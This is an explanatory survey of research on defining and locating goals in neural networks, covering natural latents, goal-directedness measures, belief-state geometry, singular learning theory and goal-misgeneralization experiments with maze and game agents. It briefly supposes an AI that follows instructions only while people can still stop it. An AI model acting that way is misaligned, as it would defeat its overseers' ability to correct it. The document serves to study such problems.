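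On the mind-first route, researchers would compare how different trained networks represent the physical world and look for laws that hold for all of them. Wentworth hopes to learn how training stores a concept without first knowing which concepts exist, and then to use networks to discover them. He says this is "sort of" interpretability. He thinks singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning, is probably a necessary foundation for this work, but the theory doesn't answer the main question of how structure in the world ends up in the weights.

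An empiricist could begin the mind-first route now, and some researchers studying convergence arguably already have. But in the 2024 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth wrote that, roughly speaking, nobody can say anything useful about a network's representations without first having a decent account of the kinds of pattern in its environment. The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 are a counterexample, because researchers found them before working out which pattern in photographs they pick up.

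### Too few examples, or the wrong parts

The commenter who accused Wentworth of generalising from too few examples also objected that natural latents don't distinguish particular objects, such as one tree, from categories, such as trees in general, a distinction linguists learn at the start of their training. Another commenter compared looking for the formula for good concepts to looking for the formula for a strong economy, since there may be thousands of separate things to understand and no central principle behind them.

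Someone discussing an earlier post, also called *Natural Latents*, worried that the theory is circular because it starts from concepts people already have, such as "dog", and works backwards to a definition that fits them. Thermodynamics, by contrast, started with a puzzle about what heat does and arrived at entropy, which nobody had been trying to define.

The most technical objection is that the answer depends on how people divide up the system. Chan and colleagues describe two particles that are always on the same side of a line. If the parts are the two positions, either one reveals which side the particles are on, so that information is redundant. But physicists can describe the same system equally well by the midpoint between the particles and the distance from one to the other. Only the midpoint reveals the side, so the redundancy disappears. The 2025 theorem doesn't remove this problem,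 because it assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on the parts, and the parts are much of what people can't simply choose, according to Wentworth's slogan about ontology.

Chan and colleagues also noted in 2023 that the mathematics found all the shared information but didn't divide it into concepts. From any part of a gear you can work out the gear's speed and temperature, but you can equally work out three times the speed plus twice the temperature, which nobody would call a concept. Wentworth says natural latents can now, to some extent, separate some summaries into components, for example by describing a circuit as individual wires and transistors.

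One reader of the 2025 update accepted that natural abstractions exist but objected that human values involve concepts such as love and humour, which depend on the kind of mind that has them. Anyone who studies a gas needs to know its energy, but an AI may not need humour for anything. Still, a system that has to predict people would have good reason to represent what they find funny, so it might contain the concept as a fact about humans. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of *Natural Latents* raised the harder problem that people often care about things that ordinary sensor readings don't determine. Two cameras might both show the colour of a sofa but not whether the people on it love each other. Love would then fail the redundancy condition, and the theorem would not apply to it.

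### Moving one person's head

Wentworth regards the natural abstraction hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, but Chan and colleagues complained in 2023 that nobody had run a major test of it. Wentworth and Lorell then tried to apply the theory, spending three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024 on an image editor that would change natural latents inside an existing image-generating network. If these latents matched human concepts, a user could, for example, move one person's head without changing the rest of the picture.

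It didn't work very well. Wentworth said the results were about as good as those of an earlier experiment on a small network trained on handwritten digits, where he had hoped only to move anything in any natural way. He and Lorell had chosen the easiest and crudest method at each step, so the failure isn't strong evidence against the theory. But he also called the project a "pretty major mistake", because they had learned so little from it. If researchers learn almost nothing when a test of their theory fails, the theory is not yet closely connected to the networks it is supposed to explain. Several weeks of applying natural latents to fluid mechanics had also produced nothing notable by the end of 2024.

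He chose images because he wants to learn about physical things, and he thinks pixels relate to them more simply than words do. He considers the field's focus on language models a mistake. Other researchers replied that text is cleaner and already expresses concepts people understand, and that general facts about how networks learn should be much the same for images and text. For someone worried about language models in particular, studying them directly has an obvious advantage.

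Few people are available to run better tests. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the subject full time. Its list of results includes condensation, a rival theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat.

Researchers using different mathematics have got further with a small network. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a method can recover a system's high-level quantities without anyone first proposing what they are. The researchers tried the method on a network trained to judge divisibility. One recovered quantity had an average correlation of 0.80 with a concept they expected the network to use. Two other expected concepts scored 0.55 and 0.32, compared with at most 0.14 for control concepts. The researchers found the scores of 0.55 and 0.32 hard to interpret, because the network may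 have used a shortcut they hadn't thought of.

### Is a goal that kind of concept?

Natural latents work best for physical quantities such as temperature. On AXRP, Wentworth grouped agency with mathematical concepts such as information, and said his framework at the time didn't handle mathematical concepts at all. He expected the framework to generalise once somebody found the right language. Chan and colleagues agree that concepts such as "agency" and "optimiser" look more mathematical than physical, and think anyone who hopes to define them this way should study mathematical abstraction directly.

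Wentworth also said that a word with no natural concept behind it can be recognised because people who use it keep getting confused when they talk to each other. "Agent" seems to fit that description rather well. He believes that agency is a clean concept that people lack the right language for, but the confusion would be much the same if there were no such concept.

The conditions may be easier to apply to a particular goal than to agency in general. Suppose some mice are identical except for what they seek, and we watch one of them in two large batches of varied mazes. If we know what it seeks, its paths in the first batch don't help us predict its paths in the second, and we can work out what it seeks from either batch alone. The goal is then a natural latent over the mouse's behaviour, much as the bias is for the coin. But if the cheese is in the top-right corner of every maze, we can't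 tell from either batch whether the mouse seeks cheese or the corner, so redundancy fails. Redundancy would also fail for a goal that affects one conversation in a million, because most samples of conversations would contain no trace of it.

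## How could a goal be defined precisely enough to search for?

What a mouse seeks may be a natural latent over its behaviour, but so may its running speed, which nobody would call a goal. Researchers still have to say what distinguishes goals from other natural latents.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has a goal if people can predict it well by treating it as if it had one. You could predict a chess program's next move by tracing the current through its chips or by reading its code, but it's much easier to assume that it wants to win and look for a good move. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance.

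This view is about behaviour, so a researcher who accepts it doesn't yet know what to look for inside a network. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system as good evidence that it really is an agent, which at least suggests there is something inside to find. But the view doesn't explain why predictions made by treating a system as an agent should keep working in new situations.

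### How many bits of cheese?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better you can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

Write the goal as a utility function U, which gives each outcome a score, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Then imagine a mouse that pursues this goal with some degree of reliability, β. If it sees s, it turns in direction d with probability

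π(d | s) = exp(β·U(s, d)) / Σ exp(β·U(s, d′))

where the sum covers every direction d′ it could take. When β is 0 the imaginary mouse turns at random, and when β is large it almost always goes for the cheese. Of all the mice that get the cheese equally often, this one is the most random, so the model assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its skill. Now choose the β that best predicts the real mouse. With n directions to choose from,

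MEG = max over β of the average of [log₂ π(d | s) − log₂(1/n)]

where the average is over the real mouse's choices.

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse turns towards it 90 per cent of the time. The best β is about 1.1, which makes the imaginary mouse match that rate. The average log probability of the real mouse's turns is then 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ −0.47, compared with −1 for random guessing, so the real mouse scores about 0.53 bits. A mouse that always turned towards the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that turned at random would score 0. A mouse that turned away from the cheese 90 per cent of the time would also score 0.53, because β can be negative.

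The corner-seeking mouse shows that the measure can separate two goals only if someone thinks to test a case where they call for different actions. Suppose a mouse always turns right. If the cheese is always on the right, the mouse scores a full bit for seeking cheese and a full bit for seeking the right-hand side. If the cheese is on the left half the time, its score for cheese falls to 0, while its score for the right-hand side stays at 1.

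If nobody knows the goal, researchers can search a large class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. They still have to choose which variables the utility functions can depend on. Any mouse that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of making exactly the movements it makes. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text wouldn't be very insightful. If researchers leave out the variable that the system's goal depends on, the score may be misleadingly low.

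They tested the measure only in a grid of 40 squares, and they warn that the calculation may be intractable in much bigger environments. They also suggest that reverse-engineering a network's algorithm might reveal which variables it aims at. Interpretability may therefore have to supply part of what the definition needs, which makes it harder to use the definition to guide interpretability.

### Reversing the controls

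*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping water, but it is not an agent under this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. It goes the way it chose 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way 25 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so the mouse gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75 per cent of the time, choosing left gets it the cheese with probability 0.7. Given time to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing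 left, but a mouse with a fixed habit of choosing right won't.

Kenton and colleagues can also distinguish a goal from a means to it. Suppose researchers make the cheese arrive at random, regardless of where the mouse is standing. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it wanted to reach a particular square only to get the cheese. MEG doesn't provide this test. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a mouse can influence whether it eats the cheese only through where it stands, its MEG score for where it stands is at least as high as its score for eating.

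Under the causal definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because if somebody connected it to a cooler instead of a heater, it would go on chilling a cold room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once training ends, the weights are fixed and the network can't adapt, so the agent is the training process. By this definition, the finished mouse network probably doesn't contain an agent.

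Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight into where simple agents get their goals. It's less helpful to people who want to know what the finished network will do. Large language models may be an exception, because they can adapt to what they read. If a model's instructions say that left and right have been swapped, and it steers accordingly, it seems to pass the test without retraining.

An algorithm can also find agents by experiment, and Kenton and colleagues proved that it gives the right answer under certain assumptions. The agents must always choose optimally and be able to respond to every change the researchers make. The researchers must choose the variables and be able to change how each one depends on the others in any way they like. Nobody could meet these conditions for a large real-world network.

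*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about systems that choose almost optimally after many different changes to their environment. Researchers who know such a system's goal can usually work out its model of cause and effect from its choices. Suppose the goal is to cure patients, and in the system's model treatment A cures 80 per cent of people with one disease, treatment B cures 40 per cent of people with another, and neither helps with the other disease. Researchers vary the share of patients who have the first disease, and the system switches to A when that share passes one third, the point at which both treatments would cure equally many patients (0.8 × ⅓ = 0.4 × ⅔). From the switch, researchers can infer that the system's model treats A as twice as effective against its disease as B is against the other.

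The method depends on knowing the goal. A mouse that turns left may want the cheese and believe it's on the left, or want to avoid the cheese and believe it's on the right. Levine notes that many pairs of goals and world models fit the same behaviour, so nobody can recover both from behaviour alone without further assumptions. This is a good reason to look inside. If researchers could read where the mouse thinks the cheese is, they could rule out one of the two explanations. But the theorem doesn't show where a network stores its model of the world, or whether it stores one in a readable form.

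### The part that chooses

Other definitions do describe something inside the network. If a system has the kind of search procedure that Wentworth hopes to retarget, researchers can look for a part that generates possible actions, a part that evaluates them, and the standard the evaluator uses. They could test a candidate for that standard by replacing it. If they swapped the mouse's target for a different square, the mouse should find its way there through any maze. Strengthening a "turn left" feature would change its next few moves but wouldn't make it good at reaching a new square.

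Defining a goal as a replaceable target within a search procedure is clear enough to test, but the definition may not apply to many networks. For example, a mouse that follows the left-hand wall of a maze has no search procedure and no target to replace.

In *High-level interpretability*, Paul Colognese and Arun Jose offer a broader definition, in which an objective is whatever criterion a system's action-selection mechanism uses to choose actions that lead to its target. In a chess engine this is the function that scores positions, and in a thermostat it's the number that represents the desired temperature. So a thermostat and a finished mouse network both have objectives, even though Kenton and colleagues wouldn't count either as an agent.

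Colognese and Jose inferred that an objective must contain information about the target and that the action-selection mechanism must use it. They admit that these properties are weak. A mouse's knowledge of its maze also helps it choose actions, and they couldn't separate such knowledge from the objective. They also had no way to find the action-selection mechanism, so they guessed that it was in the middle or later layers. Their first detector, which used probes, couldn't distinguish "go to the cheese" from "avoid the cheese". It also couldn't identify the goal of reaching the top-right corner, because every network they tried contained information about where that corner was.

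Jose had already run into the problem of definition on his own. In *Trying to isolate objectives*, he trained a network on one reward until it had learned its environment well, then trained it on another. He hoped the second round would mostly change the objective, so that he could locate it from the weights that changed. But the training could also change how the network acted and what it had learned about the environment. He then subtracted the changes from the original network, expecting it to avoid what the second reward had encouraged. After he briefly retrained it to restore its abilities, it showed no sign of avoiding it.

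He didn't write a section asking what an objective is until weeks later. He realised that a network might contain a pointer to something in its environment instead of storing its objective. Or it might have habits that different situations trigger, with no objective behind them. He told a commenter that his mistake had been to think his abstract model was good enough, and that he now saw this was "the point of a large part of agent foundations work".

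This is good evidence for the theory-first position, because it comes from someone who had tried to do without the theory. But he also learned from the experiments that he had been assuming, without noticing, that reversing a change in the weights would reverse the change in the objective.

### A mouse with no cheese

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score like MEG shows only how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it.

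Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none. No route is better than any other, so nobody can distinguish a mouse that is searching from one that is wandering. In one sense, the formula handles this case by giving a score of 0, since every choice has the same utility and the imaginary mouse turns at random whatever β is. They acknowledge this in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest score available, so all behaviours come out as equally goal-directed.

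MacDermott and colleagues have a good answer: the score measures evidence. A maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese, so a score of 0 there doesn't mean that the mouse has no goal. Researchers can then test the mouse in a maze with cheese.

Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, to eat it now or save it for later, or simply to stop being hungry. Nobody needs to choose between descriptions that predict the same behaviour in every situation. If the predictions differ, researchers can set up a situation that tests them, for example by replacing the cheese with bread. But there are endless descriptions, and some predict different behaviour only in situations that researchers can't safely create. An AI system might aim to follow its instructions, or to follow them only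 as long as people can stop it. The definitions explain how these goals differ, but they don't help researchers find out which one the system has before people lose the ability to stop it.

Rajcic and Søgaard also criticise training a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internals. Without a definition, researchers have to collect examples of goal-directed systems and hope that the classifier learns the right thing from them. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, the paper they criticise, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained copies of the language model Llama 2 7B on maths problems. Some copies learned from every word of the text and others from a single random word. Xu and Rivera thought that a system with sparse rewards has to look further ahead, so they used the one-word copies as their more goal-directed examples. A classifier learned to tell the copies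 apart by their activations, and it still ranked copies correctly when they were trained on a different set of problems.

That result shows that sparse training leaves a recognisable trace. Whether the trace has anything to do with goals depends on how good the examples were, which the classifier can't test. Xu and Rivera call their measures provisional.

Rajcic and Søgaard's own experiment is less convincing. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then used a classifier to predict from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they concluded that networks don't encode goals directly. But each task was only to separate two clouds of points, which is barely a goal. They also gave the classifier raw weights, whereas interpretability researchers usually read activations, which can be informative even when the weights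 look like noise.

They add that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. A researcher looking for a representation of cheese in its brain wouldn't find one, but finding its representation of yellow would be more useful, because the researcher could then predict what the mouse would do if it saw a lemon.

Researchers must choose which variables to measure, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that every score depends on the observer's choices. But researchers who agree on the variables and the mazes should all calculate the same 0.53 bits. Rajcic and Søgaard can accept such measures as tools if the assumptions are explicit, but they would rather simulate many interacting agents and watch what happens. They concede that a simulation may not resemble the conditions in which people later use the system.

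### What runs on a large network?

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its abilities towards a given goal. They use smaller tasks to estimate what a model can do, then check whether it makes full use of those abilities in a larger task. Most of the models they tested did not. The method distinguishes failing to use an ability from lacking it, but the researchers supply the goal and don't examine the model's internals.

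Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to combining behavioural and internal evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They told GPT-OSS-20B, a model with about 20 billion parameters, to reach a square in a grid, and trained probes to reconstruct its representation of the grid from its activations. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid made sense on the reconstructed one. This applies the point about goals and beliefs, since a move that looks aimless may be a sensible way to pursue the goal given mistaken beliefs about the grid.

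But Arghal and colleagues also gave the model its goal, so they tested how well it pursued that goal and didn't search for an unknown one. Editing the activations to move the agent or the goal square changed the model's choices only when they edited every layer at once. They write that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

None of these definitions yet yields a procedure for finding a goal in a large network that nobody has already suggested. They are more useful for testing a candidate. If the candidate is a goal, replacing it should make the system competently pursue something else. If the system's controls are reversed and it can learn this, it should change its actions but keep pursuing the same outcome.

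## Could a theory of learning or prediction guide the search instead?

Some researchers agree that observation needs theory, but want a theory of prediction or learning rather than a theory of agency. They don't know in advance whether a network has a goal, but they do know that it was trained and, if it is a language model, that it learned to predict text.

In the clearest success so far, Shai, Marzen and colleagues calculated what shape should appear in the activations of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and then found it there (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024).

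### Which coin is it?

Suppose someone tosses one of two coins and tells you only the results. Coin A lands heads 90 per cent of the time and coin B 10 per cent. After each toss, there is a 20 per cent chance that the person switches coins. To predict the next toss as well as possible, you have to keep track of how likely the person is to have coin A now.

Your probabilities for the two coins are your belief state, η. For each result x, a table Tₓ gives the chance of seeing x and ending up with a particular coin. For heads, the table is:

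| | A next | B next |
|---|---|---|
| A now | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| B now | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |

After seeing x, the new belief is

η′ = ηTₓ / (ηTₓ**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If you start with (0.5, 0.5) and see heads, ηTₓ is (0.37, 0.13). Dividing by the total, 0.5, gives (0.74, 0.26). A second heads raises the probability of coin A to 0.78, whereas tails lowers it to 0.34.

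With two possible hidden states, a belief is a point on a line between certainty of A and certainty of B, and with three it is a point in a triangle. Shai and colleagues used a process with three hidden states that produces strings made from three letters. Each letter has its own update rule, which maps the whole triangle into a smaller region. Applying these rules repeatedly produces a fractal, a pattern made of smaller, distorted copies of itself.

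They trained a small transformer to predict the next letter, without showing it the hidden states. They then recorded the 64 activations **a** in its last layer for every possible input, calculated the correct belief **b** for each, and used linear regression to find the W and **c** that best fit **b** ≈ W**a** + **c**. The fractal appeared, and it appeared again when they fitted the map on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched the inputs, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle.

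A second process produces two random bits, then their "exclusive or", and repeats. An ideal observer can have 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit but can lead to different predictions later. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95), but not distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained this pattern, and the researchers recovered it only by combining the activations of all the layers.

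It's hard to see why anyone would have looked for either pattern without the theory. That is good evidence that theory can help researchers recognise what a network represents. But the theory didn't imply that a linear map would be enough. Somebody had already built a transformer by hand that solves the second task without representing the beliefs linearly, so researchers had to look at trained networks to learn that trained networks do.

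### From coins to English

Nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for English, which would need far more hidden states than a network has dimensions. A network can save space by keeping separate beliefs about separate parts of the world. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), each symbol combined the outputs of five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. A single belief about all five would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would need only 5 × 2 = 10. During training, the network's activations shrank to about 10 dimensions. Early in training, networks also separated parts that weren't independent, even though this made their predictions worse.

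Two follow-ups extended the theory. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) uses it to interpret attention heads as moving information around in the space of beliefs. *Simplex progress report July 2025* (2025) describes networks that represent a more general kind of belief state, for processes that would need infinitely many ordinary hidden states.

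The prediction also holds in full-sized language models, at least when they read artificial data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models strings of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, 30 of them newly designed. The models had to work out each process from the string alone. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced a model's belief with a different one, its predictions usually shifted to match. However, the researchers had chosen processes that the models could predict well, and couldn't rule out that the models represent something else from which beliefs can be calculated.

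Results are weaker for text that resembles English. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used a language model to write ordinary prose while a hidden variable with eight states, arranged in a ring, slightly influenced each word. A small transformer trained on this prose tracked the variable with an R² of 0.49. A control network, trained on text in which the variable jumped between states at random, never learned the ring but still scored 0.41. Most of the first network's success therefore came from recognising how each state influenced the words. But it had also learned the order of the states, since the true arrangement fitted its activations best out of the 2,520 possible rings.

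In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched a language model reading ordinary web text, where nobody knew the right answer. He looked for groups of features whose activity formed a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and found 13 candidates. If such a group encodes a belief, a point's position in the shape should predict the next word better than any single feature does. Five candidates passed this test, and none of three random groupings did. Intervening also pushed the model's writing in the expected direction for only one of the five, which seemed to concern grammatical person. Levinson calls his evidence preliminary.

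The theory predicts which shape goes with a given process, but it doesn't identify the process that produced English. Shai and colleagues point out that any set of strings could come from some hidden process, if that process can have infinitely many states. So the theory makes a testable prediction only once someone proposes a particular process, and proposing one for ordinary text takes either a good guess or a lot of searching.

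### Corner first, cheese later

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which is about how learning arrives at one solution rather than another. The theory's central quantity, the local learning coefficient λ, measures a solution's effective complexity.

λ depends on how many nearby settings of the weights do almost as well as the best one. For example, a network might have two weights, u and v, with its best setting at (0, 0). If moving away from that setting raises the loss by u² + v², the settings that raise the loss by less than ε form a disc with area proportional to ε. If the loss instead rises by (u + v)², a change in one weight can cancel a change in the other, so these settings form a long strip with area proportional to ε^½. In general, their volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so λ is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. A small λ means that many nearby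 settings work about equally well.

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive. After n examples, it favours the region with the lowest free energy,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss of the best solution there. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 5 and a loss of 0.01, and a complex one has λ = 10 and no loss. After 1,000 examples their free energies are about 45 and 69, so the learner prefers the simple solution. After 10,000 they are about 146 and 92, and it prefers the complex one. The switch comes at around 4,200 examples.

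Researchers can't calculate λ exactly for a real network, so they estimate it. They shift the network's weights randomly many times, favouring settings that have low loss and stay close to the trained ones, then multiply the average rise in loss by a suitable constant. They can repeat this on copies of the network saved during training.

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues extended the theory to learning from reward, replacing loss with regret (how far the agent falls short of the best possible reward). They tested it on an agent looking for cheese in a grid. In about a third of the episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. At first the agent moved up or left at random. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally it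 went straight to the cheese. At each change in behavior, regret fell sharply and the estimated λ rose, as the theory predicts.

This suggests why a mouse might learn to seek the corner. If the cheese is always there, both goals earn the same reward, and Bayesian learning prefers the solution with the smaller λ, as *Patterning* (2026) explains. If "go to the corner" has the smaller λ, the theory predicts a corner-seeking mouse without anyone defining a goal. But λ doesn't show what a network is doing. Elliott and colleagues identified the three stages by drawing the agent's moves as arrows on the grid.

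A more basic objection is that networks don't learn as a Bayesian learner does. A Bayesian learner compares all settings of the weights at once, and can jump to a distant region when that region becomes more probable. Ordinary training changes the weights in small steps, so it might never reach a better solution if it has to pass through worse ones first. Elliott and colleagues treat Bayesian learning as an idealisation whose predictions need testing. They say its connection to the stages of ordinary training is a conjecture, which their experiment supports in one small grid.

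Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared the theory with a circuit they had already found by ordinary interpretability methods, which helps the language model Pythia-1B close brackets correctly. They found that the usual way of estimating λ shifted each weight by several times its own size, which changed the model's predictions. They therefore used only settings that left the predictions nearly intact.

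At the end of training, their estimate ranked the model's 144 components in roughly the same order of importance as removing them one at a time did (a correlation of 0.64). On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. They also followed the components through 154 saved copies of the model. The steepness of the loss around a component's weights usually rose and fell with the component's importance. But much of this was a trend across the whole model, and the measure closest to λ barely reflected the growing importance of the circuit's own components. Researchers hope to use such measurements to detect when a new mechanism forms. In this model, they would still have needed interpretability to identify the mechanism.

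### A physics to go with the biology

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader science, called learning mechanics, that would predict overall, measurable properties of training, as thermodynamics predicts those of a gas. Parts of it already work. For example, theorists have found a way to set up networks so that the best learning rate, the size of each training step, stays nearly the same as the networks get wider. Engineers can therefore tune the learning rate on a small network and use it for a large one.

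Simon and colleagues call interpretability "largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgement than on simple laws. They think this is natural, because nobody can write down a formula for what makes a picture show a dog. They propose using learning mechanics to establish when interpretability's assumptions hold, including the assumption that features are directions, and to explain how mechanisms form during training. In return, interpretability would supply discoveries for learning mechanics to explain. They count the belief-state work among the discoveries that have connected the structure of data to what networks learn.

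This order differs from the one theory-first researchers propose, because discoveries on either side can come first. Learning mechanics also won't produce a theory of goals soon. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology. They place learning mechanics farthest from psychology and expect it to take considerable time to reach large language models at all.

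### Whose goal is it?

Like the evidence that networks converge, the theory of prediction is about beliefs, not goals. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on exchanges between simple interacting agents, and found in them a separate belief about each agent's hidden state. In most cases they could replace one belief without disturbing the other. But an "agent" here is any device with a memory that turns inputs into outputs, and it needn't have a goal. They also proved that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two such agents responding to each other, so finding beliefs about two agents doesn't show that two agents produced the data.

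The theory might still lead researchers to some goals. Suppose a transformer learns to predict the paths of many mice, some of which seek cheese and others the corner. The kind of mouse is then a hidden state, so the network should form a belief about which kind it is predicting. If researchers used the network's predictions to steer a mouse, that belief would influence where the mouse went, much as a goal would. Language models also begin by learning to predict what many different people write. But developers usually then train them with rewards, and a theory of optimal prediction doesn't explain what that training adds.

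In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used tools from singular learning theory to change what a model favours. They worked on a reward model, which scores answers to help developers train other models. Like many reward models, it favoured long and heavily formatted answers. They estimated how giving each training example more weight would affect the model's errors on a benchmark, then reweighted the examples and retrained the model. When the worse answer had the fancier style, the retrained model scored the better answer higher 56.6 per cent of the time, up from 42.4. When the better answer had the fancier style, accuracy fell from 87.6 to 73.6 per cent.

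They did this without locating the preference inside the network or defining "preference". But they knew which preference they wanted to weaken and had a benchmark that measured it. Nobody has such a benchmark for a goal they don't yet suspect.

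## What have researchers found when they looked for goals in trained networks?

Langosco and colleagues adopted a formal definition of goal-directedness only after publishing a first version of their work on the mouse that ran to the corner. They counted a system as goal-directed if its path was more probable for an agent pursuing some reward than for a "device", which follows a fixed rule without pursuing a reward. In a small grid, they could calculate both probabilities. A path that led efficiently to the target's old position had a 99.99 per cent probability of coming from an agent, while one that got stuck after they moved the starting point had a 7 per cent probability. The definition can therefore distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. But the calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so in their arcade games they watched the agent, guessed its goal and tested the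 guess.

### Through the wall

The agent that ran past the coin might have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so "move right" was the better guess.

Inside, the agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which helped to train the actor by estimating how much reward was coming. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The researchers had rewarded the agent for coins, but the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right. Anyone who followed Altair's hypothesis that an agent contains a representation of values would probably have looked for it in the critic and wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

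*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) reports signs that agents in the same game don't represent the coin in their activations at all. If so, a probe could show that the coin isn't the goal, but not what the goal is.

The problem was easy to fix without looking inside the network, once someone suspected that something was wrong. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the original experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them everywhere.

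### Eleven channels for cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and their colleagues looked inside one of the maze networks. They assumed little about goals except that this network's goals would be places. They first studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71 per cent of them, and the researchers could use three distances to predict which way it would go 82 per cent of the time. Even after they controlled for the length of the path, the network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, ignoring walls.

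About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a rough map of the maze. The researchers looked at these maps and found eleven in which activity followed the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these eleven channels with those recorded in another maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent if the cheese was in the same place. Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network towards the matching part of the maze.

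This is a success for the empiricists, who found the channels without a theory of agency and showed that the network uses them. It's less clear that they found a goal. The edits made the network act as if the cheese were somewhere else. When the researchers subtracted the activations associated with cheese, the network often acted as if it couldn't see any. In everyday terms, these edits changed what the mouse believed. Similarly, hallucinating a sandwich can change where a hungry person walks without changing what they want. Better evidence of a goal would be an edit that left the network's representation of the maze alone and made it seek something other than cheese.

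The edits also steered the network less well than moving the cheese did, which suggests the network has other, undiscovered circuits that track the cheese.

### The goal on the map

Arghal and colleagues had the same difficulty with the language model they asked to cross a grid. They gave it a goal in the prompt and assumed that a goal-directed system would choose moves that made sense given its beliefs. On 11-by-11 grids, small neural networks used as probes identified 76 per cent of the squares from the model's activations, while linear probes identified only 39 per cent. Researchers who assume that features are directions could easily have missed this map of the grid. It was blurry, with many walls in the wrong places, but on average it put the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

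After the model had reasoned about its move, the map was harder to read but the move was easier to predict. A probe predicted the next move correctly 42 per cent of the time before the reasoning and 66 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Other researchers have found signs of planning in networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

A model can represent a goal's location without having the goal of reaching it. The prompt showed which square was the goal, so a model told to avoid that square would probably represent its location too. The two models would differ in how the rest of the network used that information, which the researchers' editing experiments did not establish.

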